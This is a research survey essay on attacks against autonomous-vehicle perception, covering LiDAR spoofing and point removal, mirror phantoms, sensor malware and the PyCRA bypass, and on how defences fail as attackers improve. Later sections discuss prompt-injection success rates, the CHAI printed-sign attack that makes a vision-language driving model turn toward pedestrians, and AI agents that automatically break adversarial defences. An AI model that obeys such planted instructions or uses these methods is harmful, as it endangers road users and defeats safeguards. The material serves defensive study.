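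They recommend making the timing as random as possible, but their figures don't consistently support this. The KITTI-trained PointPillars detected the false car in 2% of cases with the slight randomisation of the RoboSense Helios, and in 60% with the much stronger randomisation of the Leddar Pixell. The simulated scatter may also be too large. For the Helios, they measured a timing variation of about 5 nanoseconds, which should move points by 0.75 metres, but they simulated 1.5 metres. The simulated scatter for the other four sensors is also about twice what the measured timing implies. The protection on real sensors could therefore differ from the figures in the table.

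Pulse fingerprinting is meant to distinguish a sensor's own pulses from an attacker's. The Hesai XT32 sends two pulses for each measurement and, as far as Sato and colleagues could tell, accepts an echo only if the gap between its pulses matches. Random spoofing pulses matched the gap often enough to create 113 false points. The team modelled this by keeping only 100 random points of a chosen car pattern, which reduced attack success by just 3% on average. The reduction became large only when they kept as few as 10 points, and even then it depended on the detector. A hundred points were enough for the same reason that 60 were enough in 2019.

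A more complex fingerprint would need more pulses, and eye safety limits the total light a LiDAR may emit. With $N$ pulses per measurement, each can have only $1/N$ of the power, which shortens the sensor's range by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$. Four pulses instead of one would halve the range. Timing randomisation does not shorten the range, so Sato and colleagues recommend it for all future LiDARs. Their study does not cover the sensors Waymo makes for its robotaxis or LiDARs that use 1,550-nanometre light.

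### Erasing objects without copying them

An attacker can hide a car by making its real points disappear, without controlling where the false points go. The 2023 removal attack still depended on synchronisation, because it made the car's points appear so close to the sensor that the LiDAR discarded them automatically. The attack did not work on sensors that randomise or mark their pulses.

Sato and colleagues found a removal attack that works without synchronisation. It sends pulses at the LiDAR more often than the sensor fires its own, so a false pulse arrives during nearly every measurement. The sensor then records random distances instead of the object's true position. On the VLP-16, the attack removed 5,358 points, compared with 6,621 for the synchronised method. It removed 4,108 points on the Helios and about 19,200 on the Livox Horizon, but only 113 on the XT32 and 28 on the Ouster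 OS1-32, for which the team had no suitable laser.

In a test with real vehicles, Apollo's detector missed all five cars in front of the LiDAR for more than 10 seconds. The team then simulated a car driven by Apollo at 40 km/h towards a stationary one. When the attack began at least 18 metres before the obstacle, the car crashed in all ten trials with each of the VLP-16, VLP-32c and Helios. With the XT32, it did not crash at any distance tested.

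Fingerprinting was therefore much better at preventing removal than injection. The 100 false points that get through can be enough to suggest a car that isn't there, but removing 100 real points leaves most of a nearby car visible. The attack still hid the car from one detector in up to 32% of cases on the XT32, but the software that tracks objects from sweep to sweep probably filled those gaps.

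The choice of training data again involved a trade-off. The detectors trained on Lyft and nuScenes data were easy to fool with a false car, but it was hardest to hide a real car from them, because they could recognise it from the few points left after a removal attack. Those trained on Waymo's and Apollo's data resisted false cars better but missed real ones more easily. CARLO and SVF would not help against removal, since both examine evidence of a car and don't check for missing ones.

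### Attacks at driving speed

In 2023, it was still unclear whether an attacker could keep a laser on a moving LiDAR long enough to matter. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, the PLA-LiDAR attack had injected thousands of points from a vehicle driving at a similar speed to its target. But the two vehicles hardly moved relative to each other, and the researchers aimed by hand. Other tests had reached 5 km/h at most.

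In 2025, Sato and colleagues reported roadside tests of the unsynchronised removal attack against a vehicle approaching at 60 km/h. The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time as the vehicle moved from 110 metres away to 20 metres away, which the team gives as its braking distance. At that speed, a vehicle covers those 90 metres in about 5.4 seconds, so the attack lasted for most of the time the driver or software would have had to react.

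They also improved the attack on sensors with fingerprinting. The adaptive version used partial knowledge of when the LiDAR scans each direction to match the gap between pulses far more often. It removed at least 96% of the points within an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high, and at 60 km/h it succeeded in every case until the vehicle was 40 metres away. The fingerprint had prevented every simulated crash in the previous study, but it did not protect the same sensor from the adaptive attack. The earlier result remains correct for the attack that study tested.

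Injection at 60 km/h reached at least 1,000 points, five times the 200-point limit from 2020 but below Sun and colleagues' estimate of 1,500. It still required an older LiDAR with predictable timing.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle failed to detect an object the size of an SUV and drove into it. They ran this removal test at 5 km/h to avoid damaging the facilities, and used an older LiDAR, the VLP-32c. The faster tests showed only that objects disappeared from the point cloud, so no test showed the attack causing a crash at higher speed.

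### Misleading the vehicle about its own position

Driving systems also use LiDAR to locate themselves, by matching each sweep to a detailed map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes an attack on this step. In tests on real ground vehicles, it caused three popular algorithms to make position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane. The attacker first looks for places where the match depends on a small part of the scene, such as a single wall on an otherwise featureless road.

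Earlier spoofing often failed in cities and indoor spaces, which have many features to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, March 2026) reported a higher success rate in such places, using false points whose shape changes over time to mislead the matching. The paper also proposed a defence that compares the LiDAR's estimate with dead reckoning, which tracks the vehicle's accelerations and turns using inertial sensors that laser light can't affect. In tests, the defence detected the attack and reduced the position error, but dead reckoning accumulates errors of its own and can't replace the LiDAR for long.

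These attacks work without making the detector report a false car, so CARLO would have no bounding box to check. A 200-point limit for faking a car is weak evidence of how many points it takes to shift a vehicle's estimated position.

### Recovering the real echo

Detecting a removal attack is easier than recovering the objects it hides. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), cited in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026), describes a way to detect spoofing from regular patterns in the sensor's raw timing data. Such a detector can warn the vehicle, but it can't restore an echo that a false pulse has replaced, so a pedestrian hidden by the attack stays undetected.

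*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (April 2026) explains that a flooded point cloud is close to random noise and contains no structure from which software could rebuild the scene. Its method therefore uses a neural network to reconstruct the points from the full waveform, the record of all the light that arrives after each pulse, before the sensor reduces it to one distance. The waveform may still contain the real echo among the false ones. The method can only help a vehicle whose LiDAR provides the waveform, which standard models do not.

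Nonaka and colleagues try to prevent the loss inside the sensor. Their prototype chip, described in October 2026, marks each pair of pulses with a random gap $\Delta t$ and a random ratio $r$ between the strengths of the two pulses. It accepts an echo only if both match:

$$|\Delta \hat{t} - \Delta t| \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad |\hat{r} - r| \le \epsilon$$

Here $\Delta \hat{t}$ and $\hat{r}$ are the measured values, and $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are the permitted errors. A distant or dark object weakens both pulses by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Flooding the sensor can produce a pair that matches the gap by chance, but a pair that matches both the gap and the ratio is much less likely.

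With a pedestrian 40 metres away, the unsynchronised removal attack destroyed every measurement on the unprotected sensor, while the new fingerprint preserved 73%. The evidence is preliminary. The team scanned the scene twice, at two laser strengths, and checked the fingerprints in the recordings afterwards rather than on the chip during the attack. They worked indoors and tested only the original flooding attack, although they cite the adaptive version as the reason gaps alone are not enough. They acknowledge that stopping an attacker who relays the sensor's own pulses would need a separate defence, since a faithful relay preserves both the gap and the ratio.

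### Attacks that inject no laser light

In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) manipulated a LiDAR's output with electromagnetic interference instead of laser pulses. Attacks with roadside mirrors need no transmitter, and they make a copy of a real object appear behind the mirror. The mirrors reflect the LiDAR's own pulses, so every pulse has the right timing and fingerprint. The materials cost tens of dollars.

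In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) propose another defence based on how solid objects block light. All the phantom's points must lie in directions that pass through the mirror. The mirror is opaque, so a point that appears behind it can't come from a direct beam. The light also reflects off the mirror twice, so a mirror that reflects 90% of the light leaves the phantom with $0.9^2$, or 81%, of the brightness. MirrorGuard looks for large flat surfaces, applies these checks over several sweeps and deletes the phantom's points before any detector receives them.

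On nine recordings of a real mirror attack, MirrorGuard removed 96.3% of the phantom's points and left 99.99% of the others untouched. It took 59 milliseconds per sweep on an ordinary processor. In simulated drives, a vehicle without the defence stopped for the phantom and was rear-ended. With MirrorGuard, neither happened.

Bouferroum and colleagues require the defence to cover only attacks that use a mirror large enough to look flat to the LiDAR and brighter than its surroundings. The phantom must also appear within a limited distance behind the mirror and stay in view for several sweeps. The claim excludes curved or moving mirrors, mirrors that hide real objects, and the effects of weather.

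## The argument that growing capability defeats fixed-budget defences

In 2020, Sun and colleagues designed CARLO for attackers who could inject 200 points, and by 2023 attackers could inject thousands. This history fits a general argument against any defence designed for attackers of a fixed strength:

1. The defence works because attackers can't do something, such as inject enough points to cover a car.
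2. They can't do it because they lack the equipment, the knowledge or the labour.
3. Attackers acquire these things over time.
4. The defence stays the same in the meantime.
5. The defence will therefore fail.

The premises don't quite establish the conclusion. They imply that attackers will eventually be able to cause readings outside the budget, so that $C_t(x)$ is no longer contained in $A(x)$. The proof or test then no longer covers everything attackers can do, but the defence may still handle the new readings correctly. It fails only if at least one of them is harmful.

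The argument also doesn't establish when attackers will exceed a fixed budget. If a limit on attackers lasts twenty years, it is enough for a car scrapped after fifteen. Growth in capability can also level off, as it did for the number of false points on the VLP-16 once attackers could replace nearly every measurement in a sector.

It isn't always clear whether a defence depends on something attackers lack. Tests of adversarial training let the attacker know the whole network and change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and measured accuracy has barely fallen despite years of new attacks. That may be because few images that fool the network remain, or because nobody has thought of the right way to search for them.

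### Three ways for attackers to improve

More capable attackers can search the same budget better, cause readings outside it, or reach the system through a channel the designers never considered. The effect on a defence depends on whether it has a guarantee or only a test result.

| How attackers improve | Defence with a test result | Defence with a sound guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better search within the budget | Measured accuracy can fall, even to zero | No effect | 20,000 averaged slopes against k-Winners-Take-All |
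| Larger capability | The old result stands, but nobody has tested the new attacks | The proof stays true but doesn't cover the new attacks | Thousands of LiDAR points instead of 200 |
| New channel | As above, and the designers may not know what to test | As above, unless the budget lets the attacker set a sensor's reading freely | Roadside mirrors, which return a LiDAR's genuine pulses |

In most of the well-known failures of image defences, including the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, attackers succeeded by searching better for adversarial examples. A sound proof of robustness would have survived all of these attacks, although *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that smoothing certificates typically cover only changes smaller than people can see.

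Defences often do badly outside the budget they were designed for. *Auto-ART* cites a comparison called MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Under the worst of these attacks, the models did worse than random guessing.

An attacker who exceeds the budget can also get a wrong answer certified, as in the PointCert example. In 2020, Amin Ghiasi and colleagues did this to image classifiers by making large but natural-looking changes to the pictures.

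### PyCRA and the attacker's reaction time

PyCRA (physical challenge-response authentication), a defence first presented in 2015, seemed to depend on physics rather than on attackers' equipment. It protects active sensors, such as LiDAR, radar and some wheel-speed sensors, which send out a signal and measure what comes back. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) extended PyCRA and illustrated the danger of sensor attacks with a simulated car braking on ice. The driver kept control until an attacker made one wheel-speed sensor report too low a speed, and the car then skidded off the road.

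PyCRA works as follows:

1. At random moments, the sensor briefly switches its own signal off.
2. If nobody is attacking, the receiver should now record almost nothing.
3. If an attacker is still transmitting, the receiver records the false signal and the sensor raises an alarm.
4. A careful attacker watches for the switch-off and stops transmitting too, but their equipment takes some time to react, and the sensor can detect the false signal during that delay.

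Shoukry and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew how the defence worked and set no limit on the attacker's computing power. They relied only on the delay before any physical device responds, which has a minimum set by physical constants. They also added a "confusion phase", in which the sensor's signal is hard to distinguish from noise, and proved that this makes the switch-off slower to detect.

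The delay is real, but the sensor also has to notice it. A digital sensor doesn't watch its receiver continuously. It takes a reading at regular intervals of length $T$, so an attacker with reaction time $\tau$ can escape if

$$\tau < T$$

In *Sampling Race*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) used this to bypass PyCRA completely. They built its authentication mechanism into a medical drop counter and defeated it with cheap, simple electronics. A course summary of *Sampling Race* gives the attacker's reaction time as 2.8 microseconds. The original PyCRA paper used 200,000 readings a second, or one every 5 microseconds. If the sensor switches its signal off just after taking a reading, the false signal stops 2.8 microseconds later, so the next reading shows the expected silence. According to the summary, the confusion phase doesn't help if the attacker can still detect the switch-off and react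 within the sampling interval.

PyCRA's physical premise, that an attacker's delay is always above zero, was therefore true but too weak, because the defence needed the delay to be above 5 microseconds. A sensor that took more than about 357,000 readings a second would catch an attacker with a delay of 2.8 microseconds, but it might miss one with faster electronics. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) reports Shin and colleagues' view that sampling fast enough to reach the physical limit would take a lot of computation.

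The case only partly fits the argument about growing capability. Shin and colleagues published their attack about a year after PyCRA, using cheap parts that were presumably already on sale before then. Attackers may not have become any faster in that year; more likely, the assumed limit on their speed was wrong from the start and nobody had measured it. An attacker's delay may also be longer for the magnetic sensors and radio tags that PyCRA's designers tested than for the drop counter, which uses infrared light.

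### Gradual and sudden loss

PyCRA's protection ends abruptly as attackers get faster. If the switch-off always comes just after a reading, the sensor always catches an attacker who needs 6 microseconds to react and never catches one who needs 4. All sensors with the same sampling rate share this threshold, so an attacker who gets below it can defeat them all. Until that happens, routine tests with slower equipment show perfect detection even as the margin shrinks.

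A certificate also guarantees nothing beyond a particular radius or patch size. But this limit varies between pictures, so the share of certified pictures falls gradually as the attack grows, as PatchCleanser's did for larger patches.

Better search usually causes a gradual loss as well. Some of the clearest figures come from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model, made by the AI company Anthropic, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the success rate after $n$ attempts would be

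$$1 - (1 - 0.047)^n$$

which is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rate of 63% is far lower, which suggests that some targets resist much better than others. An operator who records failed attempts has some chance of noticing a loss of this kind while it is happening. PyCRA's operator would have had no failed attempts to record.

### An object that hides from two sensors

Car makers combine cameras and LiDAR partly because an object that one sensor misses may still be visible to the other. The chance that both miss it is

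$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{camera misses}) \times P(\text{LiDAR misses} \mid \text{camera misses})$$

Suppose each sensor's detector misses one object in 100. If the misses are independent, only one object in 10,000 gets past both detectors. If both detectors miss the same objects, one in 100 still gets past both, so the second sensor adds nothing.

An attacker who needed a laser for the LiDAR and a projector for the camera would have to aim both at a moving car at once. Many designers saw that difficulty as a reason to trust the two sensors together. In 2021, Yulong Cao and colleagues avoided it by making a single object that both detectors missed. An object's shape affects both the camera's image and the LiDAR's points, so one change to the shape can disturb both.

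In Fawzi and colleagues' terms, $q$ was 2 rather than 1, so the camera and the LiDAR could outvote an accurate radar.

This attack needed neither a stronger laser nor more injected points. A laboratory could have tested the car against the best spoofing equipment and found nothing wrong. Designers can't foresee an attack through this kind of channel from records of attackers' point counts or reaction times, because the channel depends on neither.

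### Malware inside the LiDAR

A sensor-level attack by definition does not alter the software, so the budgets considered so far assume that the sensor's own code has not been tampered with. Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) dropped this assumption in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*. They put malware inside a LiDAR, where it stayed inactive until a brief light signal switched it on. It could then add false points or delete real ones before the point cloud left the sensor.

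The signal worked from about 90 metres away on a stationary LiDAR, and it also worked on one moving past at 56 km/h. It didn't need careful aim, since reflections off walls were enough indoors. The signal only had to start the deception, whereas ordinary spoofing has to keep its laser on the sensor for as long as the deception lasts.

Hallyburton and Pajic tested the attack on a military-style autonomous vehicle running its normal driving software. The vehicle made an emergency stop, abandoned a mission because of phantom obstacles, and collided with a real obstacle that the malware had deleted. Its cameras worked throughout, but the results suggest that the software relied more on the LiDAR to locate obstacles.

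Random timing and pulse fingerprints do not help here, because the malware alters points that the sensor has already accepted as genuine. A budget of 200 or even 6,000 points is also irrelevant. A guarantee that treats the LiDAR as a captured sensor would still hold, since it already allows for any reading from it. The tested vehicle had no such guarantee, and one would be of limited use if the same malware were in every LiDAR on the roof.

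The attack works only if the sensor contains the malware. Hallyburton and Pajic installed it in a closed research setting with technical help from the manufacturer, so they did not show that an outsider could get it into a production sensor. They argue that a dishonest supplier or a compromised update could do so, and that digitally signing the code doesn't help if someone has already added the malware.

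### Printed text as a new way in

A change to the defended system can also give attackers a new channel. Developers are giving some robots and cars vision-language models, which process pictures and text together and handle unfamiliar situations better. Because these models can interpret written instructions, a stranger can leave some for them on a sign.

CHAI, an attack developed by Luis Burbano, Alvaro Cardenas and colleagues, uses printed signs to change what a self-driving vehicle does. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, it succeeded in 81.8% of tests on DriveLM, a driving system, and in more than 87% of physical tests with a small robot vehicle. In one example, DriveLM had been braking for pedestrians, but a sign with an instruction to turn left made it choose to turn towards them, even though it still recognised them.

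An older detector could misidentify the sign but could not follow instructions on it, so no attack budget for that detector would have included this attack. The premise that attackers improve while the defence stays the same is reversed here, because the model changed and attackers then needed only a printer. These results come from research systems and don't show how often a commercial car would follow such a sign.

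### How much specialist labour an attack still needs

A shortage of skilled labour also protects defences, because breaking one has usually taken a specialist who can read unfamiliar code, work out why the standard attacks fail and write a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of this work AI agents could do. An agent here is a language model that can write and run code and use the results to choose its next step.

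The team narrowed 612,495 research papers down to 211 varied image defences with published code. They could run the defences from only 46 papers, mostly because of outdated or poorly documented software. Some papers had several defences or implementations, which brought the total to 51. The team added 24 exercises from a self-study course that rewrites known defences in short, clear code for people learning to attack them.

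For each defence, the agent receives the code, an attack budget and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered versions of the pictures that stay within the budget. The attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half of its normal level. The team's own agent works through four tasks: run the defended network, rewrite it so that gradients can pass through it, check that one gradient step is useful, and build a full attack with many steps.

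The first two rows of the table come from the March 2025 preprint. The others come from the conference version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published in July.

| Agent | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Results on the exercises poorly predicted results on real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, yet Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises but better on the real defences.

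Most of the agents' failures were in programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the required form, made gradients available for 22, found a useful step for 13 and completed attacks on 11. None of the agents in the preprint broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Those defences may be no more robust than the others. Their obsolete code protects them only until an agent learns the old library or rewrites the defence in a newer one.

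A perfect score may also be impossible, because the team left out most variants of adversarial training but kept one or a few. An adversarially trained network such as Bartoldson and colleagues' keeps more than three quarters of its normal accuracy under the best known attack, so it would not count as broken. Some of the broken defences had published attacks that the models could have seen in training, although giving an agent the attack paper hardly improved its results.

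In the preprint, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model, so an attacker can afford many failures. All the scores in the table are from 2025, and none seem to be public for the much stronger models of 2026, so 37% is probably too low for current agents.

*Claudini* (2026) supports this guess. It describes agents that developed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents mostly combined ideas from earlier attacks, and the paper treats the result as a lower bound on what such agents can do. The agents' attacks used full access to the target model and didn't involve cameras or LiDAR.

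Cheaper labour mainly helps attackers search for better attacks within a given budget, so it threatens defences supported only by test results, especially those tested against only a few standard attacks. It can't refute a sound guarantee, and an agent that writes better attack code doesn't make the attacker's laser more precise.

### Defenders improve too

The premise that a defence stays the same is often false for software. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. But new models don't always improve much, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, compared with 20.8% for its predecessor. Schneier considers prompt injection impossible to prevent in general, but thinks developers are getting much better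 at blocking it in specific cases.

A company that runs a language model on its own computers can replace it for every user at once. A car maker could similarly send its cars a detector retrained with SVF. But Nonaka and colleagues' fingerprint needs a new chip, so it would not help cars already on the road with older sensors. Even if the premise is false for the industry as a whole, it can therefore still be true for a particular vehicle, whose passengers depend on that vehicle's defence.

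### Limits that better equipment can't remove

Some physical limits hold regardless of the attacker's equipment. For example, if a LiDAR's pulses are truly unpredictable, an attacker can't accurately place a false point closer to the sensor than their own device. A defence that relied only on this limit would not weaken as electronics improved.

PyCRA shows how easily a designer can misjudge such a limit by a few microseconds. Physical limits also usually rule out only one kind of harm. Unpredictable timing makes it harder to place a phantom car just ahead of a vehicle, but it doesn't stop the removal attack that floods a LiDAR with pulses.

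### Attacks that cost too much

An attack that works in a laboratory may never happen on a road, because an attacker who wants to stop a car can put a rock in front of it. This is a good objection to predictions that a weak defence will soon lead to crashes, but it depends on what attacks cost, which varies widely between systems that seem comparable. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated the cost of reliably getting past the safeguards of four language models. The testers found no general method for less than about $14,000 against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but they found one for under $300 against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

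The cost of an attack on one car also depends on how many others the attacker can reach. Hallyburton and Pajic point out that spoofing has to be paid for each time, whereas malware copied into a whole production run is paid for once. If installing it costs $F$ and each use costs $c$, the cost per attack over $n$ attacks is

$$\frac{F}{n} + c$$

If installation cost $1 million, it would be far too expensive for attacking a single vehicle, but spread over 10,000 vehicles it would come to $100 each, plus the cost of sending the light signal.

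## How a defence claim can be kept true as attackers improve

Once attackers can exceed the budget behind a proof or a test, the published result no longer shows that the defence protects anyone. Researchers disagree about what to do. Some want proofs that cover more attacks, some want test results with an expiry date, and others would change the sensor or vehicle so that less depends on the perception software.

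### Proofs that cover more attacks

People argue for proofs because many tested defences have been broken. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Anish Athalye with Carlini and Wagner, got past seven of the nine defences that one leading conference had accepted that year. It concluded that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. A proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no test can include, as long as they stay within the budget. People who favour proofs therefore work on extending them to larger budgets and more kinds of change.

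Cullen and colleagues agree that defending against one known attack at a time eventually fails, but they argue that certificates don't yet make a deployed system secure, mainly because a certificate doesn't show whether an input has been attacked. It gives a distance the input can move without its label changing, and it can do this for a wrong label as well as a right one. They imagine a classifier that ignores its input and gives every picture the same label with 75% of the votes. With smoothing noise of 0.5, the usual formula would certify every picture to a radius of 0.34, however many of the labels were wrong.

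Research papers avoid this problem because they calculate certified accuracy on pictures that people have already labelled, but a car's camera supplies no labels. If an attacker changes a picture of a stop sign by an L2 distance of 3, the classifier might report a speed limit with a certified radius of 1. The certificate is correct, because no change smaller than 1 to the altered picture would change the classifier's answer, but that answer is wrong. Cullen and colleagues consider a missing certificate the only reliable warning. They call the expectation that attacked pictures get smaller radii, because they tend to lie near a boundary between classes, a heuristic without theoretical backing.

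A certificate is more useful to someone who knows how large a change an attacker can make. As with PointCert, a change within the certified radius can't alter the label. The stop sign was misread because the attacker could make a change of size 3, which was outside that radius. A larger certified radius helps, but someone still has to find out how large a change attackers can make, and check again as they improve.

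Cullen and colleagues also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead people to drop other precautions, and they warn of "security theater". They grant that partial protection is better than none, but expect complacency to cancel much of the benefit. This is a prediction, because they don't measure how operators behave. Among other things, they want researchers to say plainly which attacks a certificate covers, test on data like the user's own, and develop the code in the open so that outsiders can check it.

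### Test results with an expiry date

Many researchers who rely on tests are unhappy with them too. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that a decade of work has made slow progress even on defending against small changes to pictures, and that poor testing has often held it back. Their complaint is that people don't search for attacks well enough. As attackers gain capability, tests also need to produce results that readers can compare with the attackers of a later year.

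Readers can't tell from an attack success rate at one budget what the rate would be at another, so it is more useful to report the rates at 200, 500 and 1,000 false points. Comparing them can also show whether the search for attacks was good enough. Any pattern that uses 200 points is allowed under a budget of 500, so the true success rate can't fall as the budget grows. If the measured rate falls, the search at the larger budget missed attacks.

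The curve then has to be set against a measurement of real attackers. Let $b$ be the largest budget at which the defence still meets its target, and $c$ the largest attack that anyone has achieved on the same sensor. The margin is $m = b/c$. If capability grows by a factor $g$ each year, attackers use up the margin after

$$T = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g} \ \text{years}$$

The largest published attack on the VLP-16 grew from 200 false points in 2020 to about 4,000 in 2023, a factor of about 2.7 a year. At that rate, a margin of 2.5 lasts 11 months and a margin of 5 lasts 19, so doubling the budget adds only eight months. Sun and colleagues set CARLO's budget at the limit of their own equipment, so its margin was 1 and any stronger attack would exceed it.

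Here is how such a claim might look for an imaginary LiDAR. In tests, the best attack made the detector report a phantom car at these rates:

| False points | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1% |
| 500 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 2,000 | 31% |

The manufacturer could then publish the following:

- With software version 3.1, attackers who add up to 1,000 points in any shape, and who know the detector and the defence, succeeded in at most 4% of 5,000 sweeps. The claim doesn't cover attacks that remove points.
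- On 1 March 2026, the best of three laboratories could inject 400 points into this sensor.
- The claim expires on 1 February 2027. It expires earlier if anyone injects more than 700 points, if a new kind of attack on the sensor appears, or if the software changes.
- After expiry, vehicles drive at no more than 30 km/h on LiDAR alone until a new test is finished.

The margin of 2.5 gives the 11 months. The trigger is 700 rather than 1,000 because testers need time. At the growth rate for the VLP-16, attackers would take about four months to get from 700 to 1,000.

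The growth rate is the weak point, because capability tends to jump when one laboratory improves its optics and may go from 400 points to 4,000 with no published result in between. Attackers who don't publish their results won't set off the trigger. The claim therefore needs a date as well as a trigger, though neither protects much against a sudden jump.

Automation can also reduce the cost of repeated testing. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that can test driving software in simulation, on its real hardware or in an actual vehicle, using 23 digital and 10 physical attacks. Like AutoAttack, however, the platform has a fixed collection of attacks, so a new defence would still need attacks designed for it.

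A machine can update its safety margin while it runs. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) describes a method for robots whose software predicts their own motion imperfectly. The robot starts with a cautious margin that its designers know to be safe and collects evidence for smaller ones. In a simple example, the evidence for a smaller margin is a number that starts at 1. It is multiplied by 1.05 after each step on which the prediction error stays within that margin, and by 0.55 after each step on which the error exceeds it. The robot may adopt the smaller margin when the number reaches 20, which takes 62 steps if the error never exceeds the margin. If errors exceed the margin at least 10% of the time, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the robot checks.

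The risk may rise later, so the method also leaves a margin between the risk it tests for and the risk it accepts. This works for model errors whose growth the designers can bound, but it would not work against an attacker, who could wait 62 steps and attack once the margin had shrunk.

### Pulses that an attacker can't foresee

A better sensor can limit what attackers are able to do, which is a more lasting solution than measuring their abilities every year. For example, a LiDAR can put a new random code on every pulse and accept only echoes that carry the same code. An attacker who wants to place a false point closer than their own device must send the echo before receiving the pulse, so they have to guess the code. With $K$ equally likely codes and one guess per measurement, $n$ attempts get about $n/K$ false points accepted.

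With 64 codes, an attacker who made 6,000 attempts would get about 94 points on average. That is too many, because 100 random points from a car pattern fooled detectors nearly as often as the whole pattern did, and 10 were enough to fool some detectors. Keeping the average below 10 would take more than 600 codes.

A stronger laser doesn't help an attacker guess the code, so this limit should outlast a limit on the number of points. But it holds only if the codes are unpredictable and the attacker gets no extra guesses. The adaptive attack on the XT32 matched the sensor's pulse gaps far more often than chance. An attacker can also use a mirror or relay to return the right code without guessing it.

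The simplest way to get more codes is to send more pulses per measurement, but this shortens the sensor's range because eye safety limits the total light. Sato and colleagues suggest looking for codes that need fewer pulses, or using a wavelength the eye tolerates better, such as 1,550 nanometres. Random timing needs no extra light, and they judge that it adds little delay, but it doesn't stop a flood of pulses from erasing real points.

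A second sensor of another type helps if the same attack can't reach both and the vehicle has a way to determine which one is right. Sato and colleagues also point out that the flooding attack leaves a cloud of random points that rarely occurs naturally. Software could use this pattern to recognise the attack, but the vehicle would then need a safe way to respond without relying on its LiDAR.

### Emergency braking as a fallback

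An attacker who injects a phantom car usually wants the vehicle to brake. Zhang, Luo and colleagues, in their survey of 121 papers, trace this attack through the driving software and conclude that it causes braking when the phantom is close, lasts for some time and the vehicle relies mainly on its LiDAR. Sun and colleagues recommended braking, the obvious response, for phantoms that software can't distinguish from real cars. But a rule to brake hard whenever the software detects interference would make things worse, because an attacker could trigger it with any crude interference that set off the detector, without having to imitate a car.

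Braking harder stops the vehicle in a shorter distance but requires a larger gap to the vehicle behind. A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in 23 metres. A driver following at the same speed, who reacts after one second and brakes equally hard, needs a gap of about 17 metres to avoid a collision. If the vehicle in front brakes at only 2 metres per second squared, it takes 69 metres to stop, but the driver behind, still braking at 6 metres per second squared, needs a gap of only about 1.5 metres.

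Gentle braking is therefore much safer if the obstacle is false and much more dangerous if it is real and 40 metres away. The vehicle can choose well only if it still has some trustworthy information, such as a radar reading that shows the next 69 metres are clear. It can also slow down as soon as its sensors start to disagree, since a gentle stop from 30 km/h takes only 17 metres. Slowing down makes a serious crash less likely, though the attacker can still hold up traffic or strand a car in a bad place.

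Tests of a fallback should count unnecessary stops as failures. In *AD$^2$* (2026), which tests attacks on driving software in simulation, the score is the share of the route that the vehicle completes multiplied by a penalty for infractions. A vehicle that avoids every collision by staying still therefore scores close to zero.

### When a missed sign becomes a missed stop

How much a vehicle needs a fallback depends on how often a detection error becomes a driving error. To study this, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed stop signs with the patterns from published attacks, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often several detectors missed them at each distance. They then applied those miss rates to a simulated car with ordinary tracking, planning and control software. The most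 successful attack caused missed detections 71% of the time, but no attack made the simulated car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

The attacks worked mainly at long range, where the sign looked small, and weakened while the car still had room to stop. Braking from 30 mph took about 15 metres. Between 15 and 20 metres, one detector recognised an attacked sign in 90% of frames, so the tracking software never lost it.

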